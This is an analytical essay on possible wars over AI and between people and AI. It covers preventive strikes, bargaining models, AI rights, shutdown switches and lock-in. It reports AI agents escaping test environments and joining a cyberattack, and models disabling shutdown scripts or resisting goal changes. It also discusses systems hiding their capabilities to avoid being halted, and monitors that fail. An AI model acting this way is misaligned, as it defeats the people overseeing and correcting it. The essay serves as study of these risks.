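No country has yet attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI. Several have attacked nuclear programmes, and the results have been mixed.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) uses Iraqi sources to show that before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear capability without a firm decision to build a bomb. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. It ended only after the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations inspectors dismantled equipment that the wartime bombing had missed.

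In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria. Syria did not retaliate, and it is not known to have built another.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. In June 2025, after Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear sites, American aircraft bombed three of them. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the bombing had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years. The United States and Iran were at war less than a year after the bombing.

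The attack in Syria is the clearest success. In Iraq and Iran, attacks delayed the programmes but did not end them, as in the fourth row of the table. An AI programme would probably recover faster than a nuclear one. A laboratory can copy a trained model in minutes and store it elsewhere, which Iraq could not do with its reactor. The laboratory's researchers would still have their knowledge, and other companies would be working on similar systems. But advanced chips are hard to replace, so a country that could not import or make enough of them might lose years.

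None of the countries targeted in these attacks had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 and raised the idea with the Soviet Union, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking a country's nuclear programme if they had already fought that country, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests differed sharply from their own. The United States could describe China in all three ways, but the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and China now has hundreds.

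The precedent therefore fits a smaller country better. If a government without nuclear weapons built a huge AI project that frightened the United States or China, a raid like the one on Osirak would be much easier to imagine than an attack by one superpower on the other.

### Data centres in the war with Iran

Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026, Iran, then at war with the United States, struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

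The bombings are good evidence that a government at war will attack commercial data centres, even in a third country. A data centre is large, cannot move, and needs electricity and cooling, so an enemy can disable it without completely destroying it.

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf provide almost no evidence that a government would start a war over AI. Iran was already in a war that had begun for other reasons. Amazon rents out computing power to all kinds of organisations, and no one feared that its data centres in the Gulf were about to produce a superintelligence. By attacking them, Iran could hurt an American company and put pressure on American partners in the region. Refineries and ports have long been targets for similar reasons.

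Mueller thinks the same thing could happen in a war over Taiwan, in which China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. The war would still be over territory, but it could give leaders a chance to do what they would not have risked in peacetime. A president who had rejected a preventive attack on Chinese data centres might approve one a week into a war, when much of the harm it could have provoked had already happened.

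### Making an attack pointless

Mueller groups the ways a state can prevent an attack into three approaches: protecting its AI industry, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring its rivals. Protection is expensive, and the attacker can choose whatever weak point remains. A threat to retaliate is credible against a missile attack, but a government may be unable to prove who sabotaged a training run or killed a researcher. Reassurance is difficult between countries that already distrust each other, because they tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

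In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that relies mainly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and prepare defences against new weapons that an adversary might develop with AI. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear forces safer from a first strike. "Rideout" does not require the United States to win the race or slow it down, and it would still be useful if AGI arrived late or turned out less powerful than expected. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres.

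This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which works only if data centres remain easy to damage. Mueller notes that a country might even deliberately leave its AI industry vulnerable to reassure its rivals, but that it cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability. Rideout is the safer choice if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will continue to protect countries that fall behind. If he is wrong, a well-protected American project could frighten China more than a vulnerable one, because China could not stop it without a major war.

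For that reason, protection works better with some form of reassurance. Mazarr would combine it with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Patell and Guest suggest building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the written rules that govern how American AI systems behave. Rivals would want to check that the rules were real and that nobody could secretly change them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that this is hard because military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would also see valuable commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to give military AI distinct hardware or markings, which would make it easier to check.

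Mueller also suggests that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He concedes that governments have only limited influence over this, because AI companies have strong reasons to make such claims when seeking investors.

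## Could people and AI systems fight each other?

In a war between governments over superintelligence, people would give the orders on both sides. De Garis also imagined a "species dominance war" between people and the machines themselves, and he thought people would have no chance of winning it.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems about as powerful as people. He concludes that much of what usually keeps rivals from fighting would be weak or missing.

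### How AI systems could become a side in a war

Goldstein's argument covers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's and can plan around what others are likely to do. He expects such conflicts because developers can't give a system a goal directly. They reward certain behaviour in training, and the system may learn a slightly different goal from the one they intended. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and freedom, so systems with very different goals could all seek things that people also want.

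Goldstein defines war as large-scale, violent, sustained conflict fought for some purpose, so AI systems whose goals clash with people's would also have to act together on a large scale to wage one. He suggests that AI workers might first strike against the companies that use them, then pool money for research that benefits them all and make joint decisions by online vote. Later they might set up police to protect one another, and once those police could hold off a small state, they could also collect taxes. A huge corporation run by AI systems could also reach the same point.

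He doesn't think AI systems need a government to fight, since most wars today are civil wars. They could wage a guerrilla campaign inside an existing country, most easily where the state is weak, and winning could give them a state of their own.

The gradual route seems unlikely, because people would have many chances to stop it before an AI police force could resist an army. But AI systems may not need strikes and votes, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and those copies may already share a goal. Goldstein allows for this possibility, and for a single powerful system acting alone.

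### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake and the winner would take the rest. If both sides think the odds are even, each expects to get 40% on average by fighting, which leaves 20% to bargain over. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%, and no division can give both of them that much. In this example, a deal becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

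Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely because AI abilities are hard to measure. Developers mostly measure them with sets of test questions, and nobody can convert a score of 90% into odds of winning a war. Systems also behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training, and researchers still can't reliably read a system's plans from its internal workings. There has been no war between people and AI to learn from, and some weapons that kill people would do nothing to software.

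Uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal, because both sides could be equally unsure and agree on the odds. Goldstein gives several reasons they might disagree. AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may be overconfident because they see AI as a tool that could never be an opponent. Each side may also bluff, which works better when nobody knows the truth. Overconfidence is the most convincing reason. Differences in reasoning may matter less than he expects, since today's models learn largely from what people have written.

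### Promises that a stronger AI could break

People would be like the declining state in the earlier example. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power because models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing and data, sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and increasingly help to build their successors.

Sudden gains are especially dangerous because, as Fearon has argued, rivals can often adjust their bargains to a gradual shift. But the gains may be less sudden than they seem. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When tests give partial credit, the same models improve smoothly. If they are right, better tests could make the rise of AI seem less abrupt to observers.

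Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would have little power left to enforce whatever people had promised in return. People would have the same trouble enforcing a system's promises if they let it improve itself. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, which were hard to bargain over because holding the high ground would have given either side a military advantage.

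### Why a war might have no limits

Enemies often limit a war without signing an agreement. They may spare cities, stop at a coast or leave their poison gas unused. The economist Thomas Schelling called conspicuous limits like these focal points, because each side can guess that the other will notice them too.

Goldstein illustrates the choice between limited and total war with a trust dilemma. A limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and its enemy gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

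Focal points usually depend on some similarity between the enemies. An army that spares the other side's civilians hopes the other side will spare its own. AI systems may have no civilians, because any of them might be able to fight. They may have no cities either, and some of their data centres are in human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing their own civilians.

This part of the argument is more about how bad a war would get than whether one would start. It also somewhat overstates the difference between the two sides. Data centres are large, fixed and expensive, so people could offer to spare them if AI systems spared cities. Goldstein suggests something similar, borrowing the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published "price list" that would match each city to a computing cluster. The threat to destroy data centres would be weaker against a system with copies elsewhere.

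### Goldstein's remedies

| Problem | What Goldstein proposes | A difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two sides disagree about who would win | Better tests of military abilities, research into how models work inside, war games, and AI that analyses evidence as people do | A system that expects people to shut it down for being too capable has a reason to do badly on tests |
| AI gains power quickly | Limits on the growth of AI abilities and on the use of AI to improve AI | Companies and governments that are racing each other have to agree |
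| A war has no natural limits | Separate civilian and military AI, AI systems with bodies, and a physical territory for them, perhaps in Antarctica | A territory would also be a base |
| AI systems act together | Varied designs, loyalty to existing countries, and a promise to intervene against AI revolts in weak states | Some varied designs would reason less like people |
| Peace offers AI too little | Trade, some legal rights, and a place in democratic institutions | People would have to share wealth and power |

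Several of these remedies conflict. Goldstein wants to make it harder for AI systems to organise, but a state in Antarctica would give them a government. He hopes such a state would be democratic, because democracies almost never fight each other. One common explanation is that voters dislike paying for wars and dying in them, but an AI voter with a backup copy would have less reason to fear death.

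### Trading instead of fighting

Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, develop the idea of trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). The paper starts from a world in which AI systems are property and have no rights. An "attack" by people means shutting an AI system down, retraining it or controlling it completely, while an attack by AI systems means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

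| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People leave AI systems alone** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of nothing, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

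Salib and Goldstein argue that the law makes this worse. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the law supports the company if the system resists. The company keeps the benefit of the replacement, but everyone bears the risk of retaliation.

Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, since they already expect the worst. A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. For example, if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, they would have to give up at least 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile for AI systems. People would then keep at most 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AI systems alone, so no version of the right would produce a stable peace.

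Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. A contract not to fight would be worthless because the winner of a fight could abolish the courts. But a court can enforce a small bargain, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

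That calculation treats a distant gain as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later gains counted for less, the two sides would generally just need more exchanges. This is too optimistic, because if each exchange is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 300. Trade beats an attack only if the loss of value per exchange stays below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, that is about 20% a year, which a patient trader could accept. With one exchange a year, almost any doubt about the future would make attacking more attractive.

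Even then, the rights turn the conflict into a trust dilemma, in which each side will still attack if it is sure enough that the other will. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is better unless the chance that the other side will attack is above five in six. If trade is worth 5,500, that threshold falls to one in three. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights while AI is still weak, to show that people mean to cooperate. They would not grant AI systems rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves.

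Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Jha also argued that trade kept the peace where each group offered something that the other could not easily copy or seize. People may not be able to offer AI systems anything of that kind.

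### When people have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein's answer is comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may hire an accountant even if she could do her own taxes faster, because she earns more by spending that time on legal work. Similarly, an AI system that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers if this saved scarce computing power for its main goal. The argument holds only if people don't use up whatever the system is short of. If it lacked energy, which people also need, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to take the energy and "let humans starve in the dark".

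Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines how long such trade could protect people. He borrows the biologists' word "mutualism" for a relationship that benefits both partners. In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. An AI that does not care about people will therefore pay them at most 1 − θ. People can also threaten to do damage if talks fail, and γ is that damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with everything. If people need a share x to be as well off as they were before AI, they can get it only if

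x < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose people need a tenth of all resources. If the AI would lose a fifth of its productivity without them, it gains by giving them that much. If it would lose only a twentieth, it doesn't. If people could also threaten to destroy 8% of its potential output, the AI would again gain by giving them what they need, but it would be doing so to avoid harm and would be better off if people did not exist. Mohseni does not count this as mutualism. Even when people's work adds enough to cover their needs, they aren't guaranteed a good deal, since an AI with enough bargaining power may offer them only enough to keep them working.

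Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, and the damage people can do will shrink compared with what the AI produces. If both happen, people remain as well off as before only if the AI cares about them, and the care required can be very high. For a fully independent AI and the same one-tenth share, his formula gives a minimum weight on human welfare of 14% if the AI's output per unit of resources is 1, and 94% if it is 100. The exact percentages depend on how one measures the two sides' interests. The rise towards 100% also assumes that the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's needs, so an AI with modest goals would not have to care nearly as much.

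This means that the contract rights Salib and Goldstein propose can delay a conflict but can't replace giving AI systems acceptable goals. Comparative advantage shows that people add something to what AI produces, but in Mohseni's model they have to add more than they cost. If many people can supply the same service, competition among them pushes the price down, however badly the AI needs it. Rights could even shorten the period of safety if AI systems used their earnings to buy robots that replaced human workers. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight, but somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce them.

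Mohseni's result does not predict war. He asks whether people end up better off than they were before AI, and they could accept a worse life peacefully because fighting would leave them even worse off. An AI that did not need people might also leave them alone if it had no use for their land, energy or materials.

Mohseni's model also shows a problem with Goldstein's proposal for better tests. If people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, and hiding ability takes little effort and is hard to detect, then every highly capable system hides its ability. Even a system that cares about people will hide it, as long as it values continuing to operate. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt a system based on capability alone.

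### Defeat without a war

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would never get as far as bargaining, and that a superintelligence would win without anything resembling a war. It would have no reason to reveal itself before it could act decisively, and people might not understand what was killing them. Someone playing a top chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him.

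Goldstein largely accepts this for systems far stronger than people. He writes that models of conflict do not apply to humans who step on ant-hills, and Salib and Goldstein write of such systems, "We are dead either way." They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how long AI will remain in the middle range, where it can threaten people but still has something to lose. A period of decades would leave time for trade and treaties, while a few weeks would leave hardly any.

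A quiet period would be poor evidence for either side, because a harmless system and a patient, hostile one would look the same. AI systems would provide better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view if they ran long secret operations that defenders discovered only much later, or designed complicated machinery that worked the first time anyone built it. Their view would be weaker if people repeatedly caught and reversed serious escapes while AI kept improving, or if even the best systems still needed years of experiments and human labour to build anything important. Fearon's doubt about a perfect nuclear first strike applies here too. A system that could not rehearse its attack might be unsure of winning, and would then have a reason to bargain.

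### Tools, or rivals of one another

According to Mohseni, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. Salib and Goldstein report that in tests, existing models have actively resisted attempts to change their goals. This is evidence against the view that a system's goals will always match its owner's, but fighting people would require far more capability than the models showed in resisting these changes.

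Ordinary use would test LeCun's view better than a laboratory would. His view would look increasingly right if systems worked unsupervised for months, still stopped when told to, and did not collect money or access that the job did not require. It would look wrong if systems from several companies kept working against their owners' instructions and better training did not fix this. Even if LeCun is right, someone will control the tools. Mohseni points out that those people would then be the other party in his model, and everyone else would depend on how much those people cared about them. A conflict with the people in control would be a rebellion or a war between states.

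AI systems might also be too divided to form a side. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI as one player, reasoning that the first AGI might be a single system with many copies that share its goals. But rival companies and governments are building different systems, and the fact that they are all AI does not guarantee that they would act together. European socialists had hoped that workers would refuse to fight each other, yet in August 1914 the socialist parties in both the German and French parliaments voted to fund the war.

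Divisions among AI systems would be most useful to people if the systems policed one another, and Mohseni's model shows how this could fail. Suppose well-behaved systems leave a tenth of their resources to people, while misbehaving ones leave nothing and so grow faster. If monitors catch half of the misbehaving systems and take away half of their resources, the expected penalty is 25%, and misbehaviour dies out. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty is 5%, and misbehaviour spreads. When the monitors are also AI systems, misbehaviour can spread among them too. Even in the first case, it then takes over once more than 60% of all systems misbehave.

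Developers can test how divided AI systems are by having them monitor each other. If a model reports a copy of itself as readily as a competitor's model, AI systems are unlikely to unite against people. If copies cover for each other, it becomes more realistic to treat AI systems as a single player, as Salib and Goldstein do. Divided systems could still do great harm by fighting on different sides of a war between people.

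## What can be switched off, and by whom?

People would not need to fight AI systems if they could turn them off. One of de Garis's readers suggested putting a bomb inside every artilect so that people would stay in charge. De Garis answered that this might work for an isolated machine, but not for a network that had become intelligent as a whole, because people would have to destroy the entire network to stop it. He compared this to losing the internet and all the world's computers overnight, which would leave millions of people out of work and probably starving.

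He also doubted that the bomb would stay in place. A machine that knew about the bomb and wanted to survive might bribe one of its owners, with money or a cure for cancer, to remove it. He gave a similar answer to a reader who wanted to keep artilects away from weapons, and added that there was little point in building a machine with almost no access to the world.

The comparison with the internet is the weak part of this argument because "switching it off" can mean at least four things. The times in this table are rough estimates.

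| What people stop | Who could do it | How fast | What would survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | The company that runs it | Seconds to hours | The company's other models, and any copy on someone else's computers |
| One company's systems | The company, or a government that can give it orders | Hours to days | Competitors' systems |
| The internet | Nobody worldwide; some governments inside their own borders | Minutes to days in one country | AI in any data centre that still has power |
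| All advanced AI | The American and Chinese governments together, with help from other countries | Days for the largest sites, if they agreed; years for the rest | Small or hidden systems and open-weight models |

### One model

A company can stop a model that runs on its own computers, but it may be slow to do so. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, on a task that involved searching for information. The agent should have had no internet access, but it found it could reach a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should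 then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff had to pause the run immediately if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September they took two and a half hours.

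OpenAI responded by halting the training and testing of its most capable models and permanently ending training of the model involved. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training with tighter security. This was its second pause in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, and hundreds had joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both pauses were much easier to order because they covered research rather than the products that customers pay for.

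In November, OpenAI announced a faster switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs using models in its research and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A job needs permission each time it requests more output from the model, and once a monitor marks the job as stopped, its next request fails. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, every request fails until the system is working again.

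That design partly answers de Garis's worry about a machine that removes its own switch. Some models have already tried something similar in tests. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In some runs, several of the models disabled the shutdown program. They may not have had the survival instinct that de Garis imagined, since the goal of finishing the task would be enough to explain what they did. A model that disabled Control Room would only stop itself. To keep running, it would have to forge a permission or persuade a person to grant one, so the design doesn't rule out the bribe de Garis described.

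The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. Even if Control Room had worked perfectly in September, the agent would still have been online for the 12 minutes before the alert. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents since July in which its agents acted on the internet without permission, and it is unclear how many the company noticed at the time.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has got online, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A company can isolate a model during training and connect it after release, which weakens de Garis's objection that isolating a machine would defeat the purpose of building it. But the isolation isn't perfect. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training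 environment* reports that when the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, they found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, the sealed-off simulated computers in which OpenAI runs its tests.

None of these measures would stop a copy on someone else's computers. The September agent sent messages to the outside world, but the model was still running on OpenAI's machines, so ending the run stopped the agent. If the agent had copied the model's files to an outside server, Control Room could not have stopped the copy.

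### One company's systems

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says it can also take offline the models it offers to customers. Governments can sometimes force a company to do this. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there within a couple of days. It restored the service four weeks later, after making changes. People in other countries could use ChatGPT the whole time.

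American politicians disagree about who should have the power to shut down an AI system. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that power with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. The same month, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works, Stan reports.

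A company knows its own systems and can act fastest, but it loses money while they are off. This is a more ordinary form of the bribe that de Garis feared, because the owner already earns more by leaving the machine on, without the machine offering anything.

A government has less to lose but would often not know which system to stop. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to find out was who or what was responsible. A minister who had a separate off switch for each company's AI systems would need to know that before using any of the switches.

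Even the company may be unable to shut everything down on its own. Large models run in many data centres around the world so that a fault in one does not interrupt the service, and Stan reports that the company may not control all of those centres.

### The internet

The internet has no central switch. It consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks whose owners have agreed on how to pass data to one another. A government can still shut down the part inside its borders if it controls the main providers. James Cowie recorded one such case in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011). On the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's largest providers cut themselves off from the rest of the world within about 15 minutes. One smaller provider, Noor, stayed online for several more days.

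In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States could act on a global scale, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI. He considers an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without people to maintain it, and threatens them on a huge scale.

The most drastic option Vermeer considers is exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. This would probably take hundreds of explosions to affect the whole world, and many buildings would partly protect the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI survived in shielded machines or recovered from backups, people would have wrecked the power grids and computers they needed to fight it. Vermeer considers the collateral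 damage and the risk of nuclear war too great except in the most extreme circumstances.

A global internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate, but it would also severely disrupt essential services, and it probably wouldn't work completely because data can take so many different routes. Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI to hunt down the rogue system. This would be more precise, but nobody knows whether it would succeed, and people might lose control of the specialised AI as well. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent such an AI from spreading.

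This assessment supports de Garis on one point, that an intelligent network would be about as hard to remove as he feared once it had spread through the world's computers. But Vermeer deliberately chose the hardest case, and he left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because he was looking for options with global reach.

An internet shutdown also wouldn't turn AI off. A model in a data centre that still had electricity would keep running, while people outside lost contact with it.

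### Can AI stop while the internet stays on?

De Garis wrote as if the intelligent network and the internet would run on the same machines. One reply is that the most advanced AI depends on a few huge sites full of specialised chips, so governments could close those sites without cutting off everyone's email and bank accounts. They could also turn the machines off without destroying them, and turn them on again if the danger passed.

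Switching off computers works best against the training of new models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, covers 500 AI supercomputers. The largest in early 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips and needed as much electricity as 250,000 households. About 75% of the computing power in the data was in the United States and 15% in China, although the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total. A site the size of Colossus is hard to hide. A power company could cut off its electricity, though backup generators keep many data centres running for a day or more.

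The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Stopping either company would slow the growth of AI everywhere but would not switch off existing systems, because their chips last for years.

The American and Chinese governments could therefore stop most large training runs if they acted together. Neither could do so alone without attacking the other's data centres. They would also have to know where the chips were, which is one reason Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to track shipments and use chips that can report their location. Companies might agree to stop before governments made them. Sam Altman has talked about a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but getting them to agree may be difficult (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue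 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

The reply to de Garis is weaker for models that already exist, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025, consists of 671 billion numbers, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory on those chips, which is enough to hold the model. Even if every giant data centre in the world closed, anyone with the downloaded files and one of these expensive servers could still run it.

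Shutting down large data centers would greatly reduce the number of copies running. If each copy needs eight chips, a site with 200,000 chips can run 25,000 copies, while someone with 80 hidden chips can run ten. This matters because the war Goldstein describes would require AI systems to act together on a large scale. Ten copies could still do serious damage by breaking into other computers, but most of those computers would not have enough memory to run the model.

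These numbers will become less favourable. If the number of chips needed for a task fell fourfold a year, as the cost does in Genewein and colleagues' estimate, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in three years and about 100 in five. A government can find 100,000 chips by their electricity use, but it would have trouble finding a hundred in an office building. Closing the largest sites would therefore give a government a few years before smaller ones could do the same work.

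Cloud companies often keep AI chips and ordinary servers in the same data centre, so cutting power to the whole building could also take down hospital records and payment systems that have nothing to do with AI. The operators could turn off only the AI chips, but the government would then need their cooperation, or at least a reliable list of which machines did what.

A shutdown that stopped only AI would still affect people who never use a chatbot. A program on an ordinary server may send part of its work to an AI model, such as sorting insurance claims or answering customers, and that part would fail even if the internet was working normally. De Garis was wrong to equate losing AI with losing every computer, but as companies build AI into more of their software, the disruption from stopping it will come closer to what he described.

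## Why does a technology become harder to remove the longer it is used?

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, argued in his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (*The Washington Post*, 1995), that people would lose the ability to switch machines off without ever deciding to give it up. He supposed that computer scientists would build machines that do everything better than people. People would let these machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complicated to run without them. By then, he wrote, "turning them off would amount to suicide".

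Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in his 2000 *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*. He had first read it in a book by Ray Kurzweil, which named the author only on the next page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the crimes murderous and "criminally insane". But he saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

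Joy also asked Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is less comforting than it sounds, because getting used to machines is how Kaczynski expected people to become dependent on them.

The passage doesn't explain why people who noticed the drift could not turn back halfway. Economists and historians have found several reasons by studying older technologies.

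### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British philosopher, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The historian Erik van der Vleuten uses the car as an example in an interview published by USC Dornsife. In Henry Ford's day, people could still influence how cars would develop. By the time the harms were clear, the industry had set its standards, built its factories and supply lines, and trained its workers.

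Some technologies avoid this dilemma. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have managed risks better when they understood how the harm happened, or when they could build precautions into equipment and official routines. They have done worse with broad, loosely defined capabilities, and with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention. AI has both problems, because the same model can write an advertisement or look for security flaws, and its effects depend heavily on what people stop doing for themselves.

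### Eighty people and two systems

Many technologies become more valuable to each user as other people join. A messaging app is useless if only one person has it, but hard to give up once all your friends are on it. This can produce lock-in, in which people keep using a technology because switching is too difficult or expensive, even if an alternative would be better.

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time and make a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. In the numerical version in Puffert's *Path dependence*, each person gets a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier person who chose the same one.

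While A and B are roughly level, each person picks the one they prefer, and the lead moves back and forth at random. Once A is more than 20 people ahead, even those who prefer B do better by choosing A, so nobody chooses B again. With these numbers, one wins after an average of about 440 people have chosen, and which one wins depends on who happened to arrive first. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur compared this to an island where drivers have to settle on one side of the road. Once they have, small rewards for individual drivers who change sides will probably achieve nothing.

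Adopters in Arthur's model can never switch, but lock-in can also occur when people are free to. Suppose 80 people each use one of two systems. The old one is worth 8 to each of its users and the new one 5, plus 0.1 for every person using the same system. If 20 people use the old system and 60 use the new one, each old-system user gets 8 + 2 = 10 and each new-system user gets 5 + 6 = 11. No one on the new system gains by switching back alone, and the remaining 20 gain by switching to it, even though everyone would get 16 if all 80 used the old system.

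| People on the old system | People on the new system | Value of the old | Value of the new | How many must go back together to gain from it |
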